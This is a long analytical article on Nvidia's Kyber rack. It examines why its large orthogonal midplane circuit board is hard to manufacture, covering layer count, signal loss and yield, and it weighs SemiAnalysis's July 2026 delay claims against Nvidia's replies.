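The best argument for the board is that it simplifies assembly. According to Chu and colleagues, cables were the main point of failure when manufacturers assembled Blackwell compute trays, because workers could easily scratch them or damage their ends in the tight space. Nvidia replaced the internal cables in the Rubin tray with a small midplane. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that this cut assembly from nearly two hours per tray to five minutes.

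Kyber's gain is probably smaller than that comparison suggests. Oberon's cable backplane already comes as four finished cartridges, so nobody plugs in 5,000 cables one at a time in the data centre. The small midplane in the Rubin tray also carries less demanding signals, mainly PCIe (the ordinary connection between processors and network cards) at 64 gigabits per second.

SpaceX apparently sees some benefit in a board even for 72 GPUs, where cables are known to work. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* relays a SemiAnalysis report that the company is designing a rack that uses Oberon's processors and switches but replaces its cables with a circuit board. If Kessel keeps Rubin's wiring, its single board will carry 5,184 pairs, as many as a Kyber midplane. ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA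 VR200 NVL72* (2026) expects easier assembly but doubts that production will cost less, because a defect in one layer can ruin the whole board.

A midplane also allows greater **density** than cables. Thousands of cables need space to bend and cross behind the trays, while a midplane's connections cross inside the board, and blades plug into both sides. Earlier blade servers also used midplanes, but ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* points out that those usually gave up space to holes for cooling air. Kyber has no fans, so Nvidia could cover the whole board with connectors.

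**Weight** is hard to judge. 龙 says that cables would add more than 30%, but doesn't make clear what the 30% is a share of. It can hardly be the weight of the rack, because Oberon's 3.2 kilometres or so of NVLink cable would weigh about 65 kilograms even at a generous 20 grams per metre, and the rack weighs 1,800. In December 2026 Nvidia introduced Kyber Galaxy, a 72-GPU system for satellites that it calls cableless. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) puts it at half a metric ton, less than a third of the weight of an Oberon rack. But Nvidia redesigned the whole machine for orbit, and removing the cables can't account for a saving of more than a ton.

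The board does worse on **signal loss**. 龙 lists severe loss among the drawbacks of cables, but Chu and colleagues say a board loses more signal than a cable over the same distance. Rough copper surfaces add resistance, the resin and glass cloth around a trace absorb energy, and vias cause reflections. Traces packed closely together also interfere with one another. A shorter route could make up for some of this, but Oberon's cables already average only about 62 centimetres (two miles divided by 5,184 cables).

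In Nvidia's Blackwell trays, 200-gigabit network signals had to travel from back to front through flyover cables because a circuit board would have weakened them too much. For Rubin, Nvidia moved the network chips to the front so that only the slower PCIe signals had to cross the boards. Chu and colleagues still call it challenging to drive PCIe signals over about half a metre. Kyber's midplane has to carry signals three times as fast, in both directions at once, so Nvidia depends on very good board materials.

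**Repair** difficulty depends on where the fault is. A rigid board has no loose cables to scratch, and a fault in a flyover cable means changing one switch blade. A fault in the midplane itself is much more serious because each midplane holds half of the rack's NVLink wiring in one piece, whereas Oberon's backplane separates into four cartridges. To replace a Kyber midplane, a technician would have to pull out 18 compute blades and unplug all 12 switch blades. Because those switch blades also serve the other canister, the 72 GPUs there would lose their NVLink connections until the replacement was finished.

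## Why is the midplane so hard to manufacture?

SemiAnalysis blamed Kyber's delay on this board but published little about what was wrong with it. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* quotes the firm as saying the midplane "remains challenging" to manufacture. 龙 reviewed the six posts of July 2026, and the quoted passages do not identify a failing manufacturing step, such as pressing or drilling. Nvidia has not published a specification. This section therefore has to rely on trade reports of varying quality and general engineering knowledge of large circuit boards.

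### The reported specification

The fullest description comes from unnamed trade analyses, relayed by both Tom's Hardware and 龙. The factory builds three 26-layer sections and presses them into one 78-layer board of close to a square metre. Lines and the gaps between them are 25 micrometres (μm, thousandths of a millimetre) wide or less. Impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling signal, has to stay within 5% of its target. The material is M9-grade laminate with quartz cloth and PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. A high-end server motherboard has 15 to 20 layers, according to ServerNews.

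"M9" is a performance grade for laminates. The "M" comes from Panasonic's Megtron laminates, which lost less of the signal as heat with each generation (SemiAnalysis, 30 July 2026). The industry now gives the same number to any maker's laminate that performs as well as the Megtron of that number.

None of the figures for the board comes from Nvidia or from SemiAnalysis's July posts, and some look doubtful. Two boards of nearly a square metre each would not fit in an ordinary rack, whose whole front measures about 1.2 square metres. The reported area is more plausibly the total for both midplanes, which would make each about 60 by 80 centimetres.

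The analyses also refer to "448 Gb/s-class" signalling, which doesn't match SemiAnalysis's 200 gigabits per second in each direction and probably adds the two directions together. With two bits in each voltage step, a raw rate of 224 gigabits per second in each direction requires the board to carry frequencies up to 56 gigahertz, while 448 in each direction would require 112 gigahertz. *交期最长20周，高端PCB正在卡住AI扩产*, a late November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that the board maker WUS was shipping small batches of products for 224 gigabits and had only begun preliminary research on 448. If Kyber needed the higher speed, the board would have been years from production whatever its layer count.

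### Why one board needs so many layers

The midplane needs most of its layers for wiring. On each midplane, 24 pairs run between each of the 18 compute blades and each of the 12 switch blades. Connecting the nine compute blades on the left to the six switch blades on the right takes 1,296 pairs, and connecting the nine on the right to the six on the left takes another 1,296, so 2,592 pairs have to cross the middle of the board.

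The signal pairs have to get past the connectors, whose pins sit in rows of holes in the board. If each compute connector has 19 rows, as on the 2025 prototype, four connectors stacked vertically make 76 rows. Assuming one pair fits through the gap between two rows, each layer carries 76 pairs across the line, so 2,592 pairs need 35 layers. A sheet of grounded copper has to separate each signal layer from the next, which brings the total to about 71 layers.

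This rough estimate ignores the holes for the switch connectors, but it comes close to 78. With narrower lines, two pairs could pass through each gap and the board would need only about half as many layers, but narrower lines lose more of the signal.

### 78 layers or 156?

A different layer count appeared in November 2026, when SemiAnalysis described SpaceX's Kessel, a 72-GPU rack that also replaces cables with a board. *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, and 财联社's *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026) both list 84 layers of M10 laminate for Kessel's board and 156 layers of M9 for Kyber's.

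The higher figure seems to have the better source. IT之家 also reports SemiAnalysis's remark that Kessel is easier to manufacture because it has fewer layers. That would make no sense if Kyber had 78 layers, because Kessel would then have more. The 78-layer figure may be out of date, since 东方财富网's *PCB成关键瓶颈？* (2026), published on the day of the July posts, describes 78 layers as part of an early design.

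The figure of 156 layers may also be wrong. Kessel's board probably carries 5,184 pairs, the same as one Kyber midplane, so it is odd that Kyber would need almost twice as many layers. Since 156 is exactly twice 78, someone may have added together the layers of the two midplanes in a rack. Or Nvidia may have doubled the number of layers because the first version lost too much signal or had too little room for its wiring.

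In November 2025, the market research firm TrendForce (2025) gave a third figure, writing that the midplane and some other boards of the Rubin generation would have up to 104 layers, also in M9-class material. It did not mention Kyber in that passage and may have meant the small midplane in Rubin's compute trays. But 78, 104 and 156 are all multiples of 26, which may mean that suppliers were trying stacks of three, four and six similar sections. The examples below use 78 layers, and a 156-layer board would be harder to make at nearly every step.

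### From copper foil to finished board

A factory starts with thin sheets of laminate with copper foil on both faces. It covers the copper with a light-sensitive film, hardens the film with a laser wherever a trace should be, washes away the rest of the film and dissolves the bare copper. The etching liquid removes copper sideways as well as downward, so the edges of each trace are always slightly off from the laser pattern. By a standard formula for traces between two ground sheets, a width error of about 3 μm would use up the whole 5% impedance tolerance on a 25 μm line, compared with about 11 μm on a 125 μm line. For very fine lines, factories often start with much thinner copper and build up the traces by plating, which is more accurate but costs more. Cameras then inspect every sheet, since a bad one is still cheap to throw away.

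In the press, the sheets alternate with layers of cloth soaked in half-cured resin. Heat melts the resin, pressure forces it into the spaces between the traces, and it hardens into insulation. 钛媒体 lists alignment and pressing as the first two difficulties at 78 layers, because small shifts between layers spoil the later drilling and trapped bubbles can make the layers separate. Both difficulties grow with the board's size. If one sheet shrinks by 0.01% more than its neighbours, a pad 60 centimetres from the fixed corner ends up 60 μm out of place. On a board 20 centimetres wide, the same shrinkage would move a pad at the far edge by 20 μm. A thick stack also heats from the outside in, so the resin in the middle melts and hardens later than the resin near the faces.

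Cooling also causes problems because the materials contract by different amounts. Quartz hardly contracts, copper contracts more, and PTFE contracts a great deal unless the cloth holds it in place. If a board 8 millimetres thick (about 0.1 millimetres per layer) cooled by 180°C, and one half contracted by one part per million more per degree than the other, the board would bow by about 1.5 millimetres over 60 centimetres. Dozens of rigid connectors have to sit on that surface and line up with the blades. Engineers try to prevent bowing by making the stack symmetrical, with the same materials at the same distance from the middle, but small differences between batches of laminate remain.

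The holes are another difficulty. Both conductors of a pair have to enter the board from one connector and leave through another, so the 5,184 pairs on one midplane need 20,736 signal connections, plus many more for ground. If these are ordinary drilled holes, a hole 0.3 millimetres wide through 78 layers is about 26 times as deep as it is wide, compared with nearer ten on ordinary boards. A thin drill bends as it goes down, and quartz fibres are hard enough to wear it out quickly. If it drifts, it can miss its pad or cut into a neighbouring trace.

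The factory plates the inside of each hole with copper to connect it to the layers. Fresh plating solution does not easily reach the middle of a deep hole, so the copper tends to be thinnest there. Later heating can crack this thin copper, because the resin expands more than the copper and stretches it. Hardly anything sticks to PTFE, so the factory has to treat the hole walls chemically or with plasma before plating.

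A plated hole normally runs through the whole board, even if the signal leaves it at layer 20. The copper plating through the remaining 58 layers forms a dead end, called a stub, nearly 6 millimetres long. Part of the signal runs down the stub and bounces off the end. If the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long, the echo returns exactly out of step with the signal and cancels it. At 56 gigahertz that happens with a stub of only about 0.7 millimetres. Factories therefore remove the unused copper by back-drilling, which means drilling into the hole again from the far side with a slightly wider bit. The drill has to stop a few tenths of a millimetre short of the layer in use. If the press has left the board 3% thicker in one place than in another, that layer may be a quarter of a millimetre away from the depth the drill is set for.

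Building the board in sections makes the holes shallower. A hole through a single section of 26 layers is only about 2.6 millimetres deep, and the factory can drill, plate and back-drill it before the final pressing. But the signals enter at the front of the board and leave at the back, so the sections need thousands of connections between them. One method fills small holes with copper paste, which fuses under heat and joins the sections in the press. According to 钛媒体, the Chinese manufacturer Victory Giant is exploring copper-paste joining for boards of more than 70 layers, though the article does not connect this work to Kyber. With any method, the factory has to align the finished sections and heat them a second time in the final pressing.

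Electrical testing comes last. Probes can find broken connections and short circuits, but a board with neither may still be useless because its traces lose too much signal or its stubs are too long. The factory therefore also has to measure impedance and loss, usually on sample traces at the edge of the board. Testing sample traces cannot detect a single badly back-drilled hole among 20,000, so that fault may not show up until the rack is running and one link keeps failing.

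### Keeping the signal readable

Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age* recounts how designers of fast equipment switched from boards like this one to cables because even short traces on a circuit board lost and distorted too much of the signal. Kyber returns to a board, at higher speeds than those designers faced.

I-Connect007, a magazine for circuit-board engineers, recommends insulation with a dissipation factor of 0.002 for signals of 224 gigabits per second. The dissipation factor measures how readily a material turns the signal's energy into heat. The table applies that value to a half-metre route, about as far as a signal has to travel between blades at opposite edges of the midplane. It assumes perfectly smooth copper 15 μm thick and a frequency of 56 gigahertz. Ten decibels (dB) of loss means a tenth of the power arrives, and 20 means a hundredth.

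| Half a metre of trace at 56 GHz | Lines 125 μm wide | Lines 25 μm wide |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the copper | 10 dB | 34 dB |
| Loss in the insulation | 9 dB | 9 dB |
| Total | 19 dB | 43 dB |
| Share of the power that arrives | about 1/80 | about 1/20,000 |

These rough calculations suggest that Nvidia is unlikely to run 25 μm lines across the whole board. Better laminate could halve the loss in the insulation but would not reduce the 34 decibels lost in the copper. Lines that fine are more common in the small boards inside chip packages. Tom's Hardware applies the 25 μm figure only to the spacing between traces, whereas 龙 also applies it to their width, which may be a mistake. The figure could also describe short stretches where traces squeeze past connector holes.

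Real copper performs worse than the table shows because its surface is rough. At 56 gigahertz the current flows in about the outer 0.3 μm of the conductor, and bumps on the surface lengthen its path. 钛媒体 reports that AI server boards increasingly use very smooth foil for this reason. TrendForce lists a grade of this foil, along with quartz-type cloth, for the Rubin boards. However, resin bonds less firmly to smooth foil when the board is pressed, so the layers separate more easily.

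The cloth matters because a pair of conductors only works if the signals on both arrive together. A signal travels more slowly beside a glass thread than beside the resin between threads, so if one conductor follows a thread and the other a gap, their signals arrive at different times. A 1% difference in permittivity, the property that sets the signal's speed, would put them about 15 picoseconds apart after half a metre, which is longer than the 9 or 10 picoseconds each voltage step lasts. I-Connect007 recommends cloth with flattened, spread-out threads to even out the differences. Quartz also helps because its permittivity is closer to the resin's than that of ordinary glass is.

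Even a 5% impedance error, the most the tolerance allows, reflects about 2.6% of the signal's voltage as an echo. That would be harmless on most connections, but Kyber's pairs carry signals in both directions, so the echo overlaps the incoming signal. If the incoming signal has shrunk to a tenth of its original voltage, the echo is about a quarter as large as the signal the chip must read. The chip can subtract a constant echo, but each pair has many echoes, from connectors and holes as well as traces, and they shift slightly as the board warms up.

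Crosstalk has a similar effect, except that the unwanted signal comes from a neighbouring pair. More space between pairs reduces it, as do ground sheets and rows of grounded holes. I-Connect007 treats such rows as part of the design at 224 gigabits and advises replacing ordinary through-holes with the much shorter holes used in high-density boards. These measures take up room, and the midplane has little to spare. Widening the traces to reduce loss, or spacing them out to reduce crosstalk, soon requires more layers, which make the holes deeper.

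### How many boards would be good?

Neither Nvidia nor SemiAnalysis has published a yield, the share of finished boards that work. A simple calculation can still show why the layer count matters so much. Suppose that each layer has the same chance of coming out right, that the layers succeed or fail independently, and that one bad layer ruins the board. The yield is then the chance for one layer multiplied by itself once for every layer:

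| Layers | If each layer succeeds 99% of the time | If each succeeds 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (server motherboard) | 82% | 98% |
| 26 (one section) | 77% | 97% |
| 78 | 46% | 92% |
| 84 (Kessel) | 43% | 92% |
| 156 | 21% | 86% |

A process that loses 18% of ordinary boards would lose more than half of the 78-layer ones. Each rack needs two good midplanes, so the factory has to start an average of 4.4 boards per rack at a 46% yield, compared with 2.2 at a 92% yield.

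Testing the sections before the final pressing avoids much of the waste. Suppose a factory makes 100 sections of 26 layers, and each layer succeeds 99% of the time. If the factory presses the sections together untested, it gets 33 boards, of which about 15 work. If it tests first, it discards 23 sections and presses the other 77 into 25 boards, which all work if the final pressing never fails. The final pressing surely does fail sometimes. If it ruined three boards in ten, the factory would end up with about 18 good boards by testing first, enough for nine racks, and about 11 without testing, enough for five. A failure at this stage would also waste more than an earlier one, because it would destroy three sections that had passed their tests.

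The assumption that layers fail independently is not strictly true. Cameras catch many etching faults before pressing, and a bad pressing tends to spoil many layers at once, so several faults end up in one board rather than across several. The holes may matter more than the layers. For nine boards in ten to have no bad hole among 20,736, no more than about five holes in a million can fail.

Chip makers often salvage a defective chip by switching off the faulty part. Doing the same with the midplane would be awkward, because a GPU has no second pair to the same switch chip, and software would have to route traffic around a dead pair. Nvidia could perhaps accept a few faults per board or use the spare pairs in the connectors, but neither option appears in the published accounts of the design.

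Nvidia showed a midplane on stage in March 2026, but the demonstration did not establish how many boards the factory had scrapped before producing it, or whether it could carry signals at full speed. "Manufacturability" could refer to either problem. 东方财富网 cites CITIC Securities, a Chinese brokerage, as saying that the midplane is far more demanding than ordinary boards in several areas, including yield and consistent impedance. That is consistent with the physics, but it is an analyst's judgement of the design, not a report from a factory.

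### Suppliers and attempted fixes

The supplier Victory Giant says it can make boards with more than 100 layers, according to 钛媒体. That is enough layers for Kyber's midplane, but the claim doesn't include the boards' size, speed or yield, so it is weak evidence that the company could manufacture the midplane. The article doesn't name Victory Giant or WUS as the midplane's maker.

The most visible experiments are with materials. Before the March 2026 show, the semiconductor newsletter SEMIVISION reported, citing people in the circuit-board industry, that Nvidia was evaluating M9 laminate for midplanes. The research firm Yole also expects M9 in Rubin Ultra systems, according to 钛媒体. An unsigned post on longform.social, which is weak evidence, describes tests of the next grade, M10, for the orthogonal backplane. According to the post, final results were expected in the second quarter of 2026,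 and mass production in the second half of 2027 if the material passed. If those dates are right, an M10 midplane could hardly have reached customers in volume in 2027, because the laminate must be available before the boards can be pressed, tested and installed.

A better laminate would leave more of the loss budget for everything else, as would the co-packaged copper that Nvidia was considering for the switch blades. The laminate wouldn't directly improve layer alignment or make the holes shallower, but it could help with both if engineers used the extra loss budget to make the lines narrower and remove some layers.

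The suppliers are also short of capacity. On 19 November 2026 the Global Electronics Association, a trade body, warned that boards with many layers were taking 16 to 20 weeks or longer to arrive. Its September figures, as reported by 钛媒体, showed orders up 56% from a year earlier but shipments up only 13%. The association expected real relief around the middle of 2028. *The AI-Driven High-End PCB Supercycle* (Liao, 2026) adds that Japanese companies have a near-monopoly on some of the specialty glass, although Chinese manufacturers are trying to enter the market.

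In its July posts, SemiAnalysis blamed the difficulty of making the board reliably, rather than a laminate shortage. But each problem makes the other worse. A factory that scraps half its midplanes uses twice as much scarce laminate for every good one. Waiting for boards also delays design fixes. If each new version took 18 weeks to arrive, engineers could try fewer than three in a year. Prototype orders usually arrive faster than that but cost more.

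Kessel, which SemiAnalysis called a "mini Kyber", is the clearest attempt at an easier board. By the November figures, it has a little over half of Kyber's layers but uses more expensive M10 laminate. An 84-layer board is still extremely hard to make, as 财联社 points out. IT之家 reports that SemiAnalysis was not sure the changes would be enough, and that it was still unclear whether a midplane of the smaller size would work in practice.

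## What did SemiAnalysis report, what did Nvidia deny, and what has emerged since?

SemiAnalysis published its claims about Kyber in six posts on X on Sunday 5 July 2026. It was already Monday morning in Asia, and 龙 noted that trading had not yet begun. SemiAnalysis began the first post with "MASSIVE DELAY" and wrote that Huang had shown the rack on stage only three months earlier, though it had been nearly four. Nvidia gave a four-word reply about a day later.

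### What the posts claimed

SemiAnalysis's central claim was that Kyber NVL144 had slipped by more than 12 months, into 2028. Nvidia had announced the rack for the second half of 2027, so if SemiAnalysis was counting from that date, it expected Kyber in the second half of 2028.

The posts that 龙 quotes don't make clear whether SemiAnalysis meant the first racks or racks in volume. Nvidia could deliver a few racks to a favoured customer long before it could supply hundreds, because a factory that scraps most of its midplanes still produces some good ones. If Nvidia shipped ten racks in December 2027 and the rest a year later, it could reasonably say it had kept its date, and SemiAnalysis could reasonably say the product had slipped to 2028.

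SemiAnalysis attributed the delay to the midplane. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* notes that SemiAnalysis blamed only the difficulty of making the board itself, not a defective chip or mounted component.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled NVL72x2, a stopgap made of two Oberon racks joined back to back, after cloud companies objected. If true, this supports the claim about Kyber, since Nvidia would have had little reason to develop an awkward substitute for a rack that was on schedule. But Nvidia may only have wanted a backup, and both claims come from SemiAnalysis.

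SemiAnalysis was less certain about NVL576, which joins eight Oberon racks partly by optical links. It said NVL576 was likely to be late or limited to small volumes because of problems with co-packaged optics. According to 龙, the firm had already written in March that NVLink switches with co-packaged optics would not be ready until the Feynman generation, so this part of the thread may be based more on that forecast than on new information.

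The firm concluded that Nvidia had "no proven solution to expand the scale-up world size for Rubin Ultra", meaning Rubin Ultra would be limited to Oberon's 72 GPUs until that changed. This conclusion depends on the firm's earlier claims and would be wrong if Kyber were on time. Because the firm wrote "proven", its conclusion is also compatible with NVL576 shipping in small numbers.

None of the quoted posts names a supplier, customer or document, or gives a yield or test result. That is normal in reporting on supply chains, because a board maker that talked openly about Nvidia's problems would probably lose the contract, but outsiders cannot check the claims directly. Other journalists would find it easier to confirm the claim about NVL72x2 than the one about the midplane. Several cloud companies must have seen plans for NVL72x2 in order to reject it, so a fair number of people outside Nvidia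 would know whether it existed, while far fewer would know the state of the midplane.

### Errors in the retelling

Some details changed as the story quickly spread. The most confusing error was in Tom's Hardware, which described the midplane as a board that "connects eight Oberon racks between the NVSwitches". The midplane is inside a Kyber rack. The eight Oberon racks belong to NVL576, which connects them with optics rather than a circuit board.

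Tom's Hardware probably made the mistake by joining the end of one sentence to the beginning of the next. In the post that 龙 quotes, SemiAnalysis blames the midplane for Kyber's delay, and in the next sentence describes NVL576 as connecting eight Oberon racks through co-packaged optics between their switches. The Tom's Hardware article later describes both systems correctly.

Wrongly saying that the faulty board connected Oberon racks makes the problem look much bigger, because Nvidia was already building that design for Rubin. Oberon uses cables for NVLink, so problems with Kyber's midplane do not affect it.

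Other outlets changed how certain or specific the claims were. DoNews' *英伟达AI机架系统Kyber或推迟至2028年发布* (2026) is a short news item with a notice that an AI model generated it. TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) is a Taiwanese report based on CNBC's coverage.

| Outlet | What it published | What SemiAnalysis had claimed |
|---|---|---|
| DoNews | The board's yield and production capacity are too low for mass production | The board is hard to manufacture |
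| The Next Web | Nvidia cannot yet build the board at scale | The board is hard to manufacture |
| TechNews | Kyber may slip by over a year, to 2028 at the earliest | Kyber has slipped by over a year, to 2028 |
| Tom's Hardware, after 15 July | NVL576 "has also been postponed" or will ship in small quantities | NVL576 will probably be late or ship in small quantities |

The versions from DoNews and The Next Web may well be right, since a board that is hard to make usually has a low yield. But neither outlet cites a factory or a figure, so their wording isn't extra evidence. DoNews, The Next Web and TechNews all credit CNBC, which was reporting what SemiAnalysis had said, so their reports of the delay all come from one source.

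Something similar happened to a report from the week before. On 30 June, Shilov (2026) used "reportedly", "claims" and "purportedly" in the headline of *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. Six days later, his colleague at Tom's Hardware wrote without qualification that Nvidia had dropped the larger GPU "last week". By then SemiAnalysis had repeated the claim, but Nvidia had not confirmed it. "Last week" was also when the news appeared, not necessarily when Nvidia made the decision.

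### Warnings before July

The reported cancellation of the four-die GPU was the most recent sign that Nvidia's plans for 2027 were changing, but it doesn't explain the trouble with the midplane. The smaller GPU would make Kyber easier to power and cool. But if the number of packages and their NVLink speed stayed the same, a two-die package would need as many signal pairs as a four-die one, so the midplane would be just as hard to make.

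In a more relevant warning, SemiAnalysis reportedly said that large-scale shipments of Nvidia's 800-volt power system had moved to 2028. This comes from Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, which took the forecast from another news service, Odaily. The same account said co-packaged optics would ship in smaller numbers than the market expected in 2027 and reach mass production only in 2028 or 2029, because of poor yields in connecting the optical engines, the difficulty of integrating them with the switch chips, and cost.

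The Coinlive item is an undated, second-hand summary of research that SemiAnalysis sells. It probably predates the July posts, because it mentions only "schedule pressure" on suppliers for Rubin Ultra and Kyber, not a one-year delay to Kyber.

Nvidia had planned to introduce 800-volt data centres together with Kyber. If large-scale shipments of the power system would not start until 2028, Kyber seemed unlikely to arrive in large numbers in 2027. Coinlive adds that 400-volt equipment was still on course to ramp up from 2026. Nvidia designed the converters on its blades for 800 volts, though 400 might otherwise have worked electrically. A 600-kilowatt rack would need 1,500 amps at that voltage, and Nvidia's busbars can carry 5,000.

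The forecast supports the July claim less than an independent one would, because SemiAnalysis made both and an error about Kyber could have produced both. The rack's schedule could also have determined the equipment's, rather than the reverse, because suppliers would have little reason to ship 800-volt equipment in bulk before the rack that needed it was ready. Nvidia's published plan doesn't contradict the forecast, because its dates of late 2026 and 2027 were for the first products, not large volumes.

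Huang did not give a date for Rubin Ultra in his March 2026 keynote. This was another possible sign, but on its own it was a small omission in a long speech.

The timing of the M10 laminate tests is suggestive too. According to the unsigned longform.social post, final results were due in the quarter that ended five days before SemiAnalysis published its thread. Bad results would explain a sudden change of schedule, but SemiAnalysis did not mention any such tests in the posts that 龙 quotes.

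### "Our roadmap is intact"

An Nvidia representative sent Tom's Hardware the reply, which read in full, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware added it to its article on the afternoon of 6 July, California time. Tom's Hardware asked follow-up questions, but Nvidia gave no further details.

The sentence could mean at least three things:

- Kyber would still ship in the second half of 2027, as Nvidia had announced.
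- Nvidia would still make every product on the roadmap, but some of them later than planned.
- Nvidia had already changed the roadmap and was keeping to the new version.

Tom's Hardware raised the last possibility itself and later concluded that the statement "neither confirms nor denies the report". That seems right, because SemiAnalysis never claimed that Nvidia had abandoned Kyber, and Nvidia could call its roadmap intact even if Kyber arrived a year later.

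Several outlets nevertheless presented the reply as a denial. DIGITIMES's *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (2026) has "Nvidia denies rumor" in its headline. Li (2026) wrote in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* that Nvidia had denied the delay and said its product roadmap "remains unchanged". TechNews also used the Chinese for "unchanged" in its headline. The Next Web reported that Nvidia did not comment, presumably because its article appeared before the reply.

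"Unchanged" is stronger than "intact" because a roadmap normally gives dates, and an unchanged roadmap would keep them. Nvidia may have given the Taiwanese press a fuller statement, but Tom's Hardware printed the same four words again more than a week later. Most likely the writers in Taiwan paraphrased those words and made Nvidia's position sound firmer than it was.

Nvidia's vagueness is mild evidence that something had changed. If Kyber had been on schedule, the company could have ended the story by saying that the rack would ship in 2027. It might have declined to say so anyway, since companies often refuse to discuss the schedules of unfinished products, and repeating the date in July 2026 would have been embarrassing if the board failed later. Nvidia also didn't say that the four-die GPU was still planned, which would have been an easy way to deny its cancellation. If the company had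 cancelled it, "intact" could not have meant that everything was as Huang had presented it in March.

### What Huang denied in Tokyo

On the sidelines of an event in Tokyo on 15 July, reporters asked Huang about delays. He said the reports were "not true" and that "Vera Rubin is already in production." Bloomberg carried the remarks, and other outlets repeated them.

But Vera Rubin goes into Oberon racks, and Kyber was for its successor. Tom's Hardware noticed that Huang had not addressed Kyber, "or perhaps he wasn't asked". In the quotation it printed, the words identifying what was "not true" are in square brackets, meaning an editor added them. Without the exact question, readers can't tell from Huang's own words which reports he was rejecting.

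*Nvidia's Rubin reassurance protects a much bigger AI bet*, a TheStreet article syndicated in the Miami Herald, also relies on Bloomberg and says Huang was rejecting reports of manufacturing trouble with "a specialized circuit board", which adds to the confusion. That sounds like Kyber's midplane, which had been in the news for ten days. A reporter may have asked about the midplane and received an answer about Vera Rubin. But Rubin's compute trays also contain a small midplane, so the question could have concerned a different board. The product names are confusing too, since people also call the later product "Vera Rubin Ultra".

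Whatever Huang was asked, the reason he gave applies only to Vera Rubin, which was already in production and so had evidently got past any problems that would have prevented it. Kyber was at least a year from launch even on Nvidia's original schedule, so the same reasoning could not apply to it.

Huang turned out to be right about Vera Rubin. Nvidia announced on 17 November that the NVL72 rack had shipped. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought it into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. This is a reason to take Nvidia's specific denials seriously, but its July 2026 reply about Kyber was not specific.

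### Word from the supply chain

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese publication that covers electronics manufacturers, reported on 7 July that its sources in Taiwan's supply chain thought the issue was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap, its market dominance or the global supply of servers.

That judgement concerns the effects of a delay, and could be correct whether or not Kyber was late. Nvidia can put Rubin Ultra GPUs into Oberon racks, so a delay to the Kyber rack need not delay the chip. The Taiwanese companies that assemble servers also have an interest in preventing alarm. They were already producing Oberon racks in large numbers, and SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell many more of them to make up for Kyber.

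The circuit-board shortage is better independent evidence, though it is indirect. The Global Electronics Association expected no real relief until around the middle of 2028, which would make it harder for Nvidia to recover lost time. But that forecast covers the whole industry, and Nvidia can probably get priority from most suppliers.

### What Nvidia said in the autumn

On 12 October, Nvidia made its next large set of rack announcements at the Open Compute Project summit, where companies share hardware designs. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the main contribution was the design of the Vera Rubin rack and its compute trays. Nvidia also released components for liquid cooling and connections within the rack. Joe DeLaere, who leads Nvidia's work on AI infrastructure solutions, told the audience that the industry's real bottleneck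 was "how fast the world can manufacture and deploy AI factories".

This is weak evidence about Kyber, because Nvidia had good reason to publish the design it was shipping, which other manufacturers could use at once, and to keep an unfinished one to itself. DeLaere's remark does show that Nvidia was focused that autumn on the design it was shipping. Factories already knew how to build it, so it was worth more to Nvidia in the short run than a denser design they could not yet make reliably.

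Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November, shortly before its November results. Its board chair told investors that Huang resigned after a disclosure about his personal behaviour. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and said in the press release of 17 November that "our roadmap is on track".

"On track" is a little closer to a promise about dates than "intact". But Kress named only Vera Rubin in that statement, and neither it nor the July reply gives a year for Kyber.

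In his account of the earnings call, Kerravala writes that the roadmap was set through Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. This is the clearest sign that Nvidia still expected to launch the Rubin Ultra GPU in 2027. It is also consistent with SemiAnalysis's report that the GPU would come in Oberon racks and the Kyber rack would come later.

If SemiAnalysis meant the second half of 2028, Kyber would arrive in the same year as Feynman, the next GPU generation. Nvidia had already planned to use Kyber racks for Feynman too, in groups of eight. Customers might then have only a few months to buy Kyber with Rubin Ultra before Feynman appeared. Nvidia could even skip that combination and introduce the rack with Feynman. It has not announced such a plan, but the plan would still allow it to launch both GPUs in the promised years and describe its roadmap as on track.

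Management also raised its growth forecast for the 2028 fiscal year from 70% to about 75%. That fiscal year ends in January 2028 and includes the whole period in which Kyber was originally supposed to launch. The higher forecast is consistent with Kyber being on time, but also with a serious delay if, as SemiAnalysis predicted, extra Oberon sales fill the gap.

Nvidia's introduction of Kyber Galaxy, a satellite system, in December shows that it had not dropped the Kyber brand. But the system uses the current Rubin generation and has half as many GPUs as the 144-GPU rack, so it offers little evidence of when Nvidia can make the midplanes for that rack.

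### SemiAnalysis's record

In November SemiAnalysis was still unsure that even the simpler board in SpaceX's Kessel rack would work. It had probably not changed its mind about Kyber since July, because this doubt would be strange if it had learned that Kyber's much larger board was back on schedule.

The closest precedent for the July dispute is the Blackwell delay of 2024. That August, after press reports that the chip was running late, Nvidia said production was on track to ramp up in the second half of the year. SemiAnalysis published a technical account that blamed the delay largely on the packaging that joins Blackwell's two dies. Later that month, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed one of the chip's masks, the stencils for printing its circuits, to improve the yield. In October, Huang acknowledged a design flaw. Nvidia still began shipping Blackwell before the end of the year, so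 its reply had also been accurate.

A single case is weak evidence of a track record, and SemiAnalysis was not the first to report that delay. But the case shows that a carefully worded reassurance from Nvidia can be true even when the rumoured problem is real.

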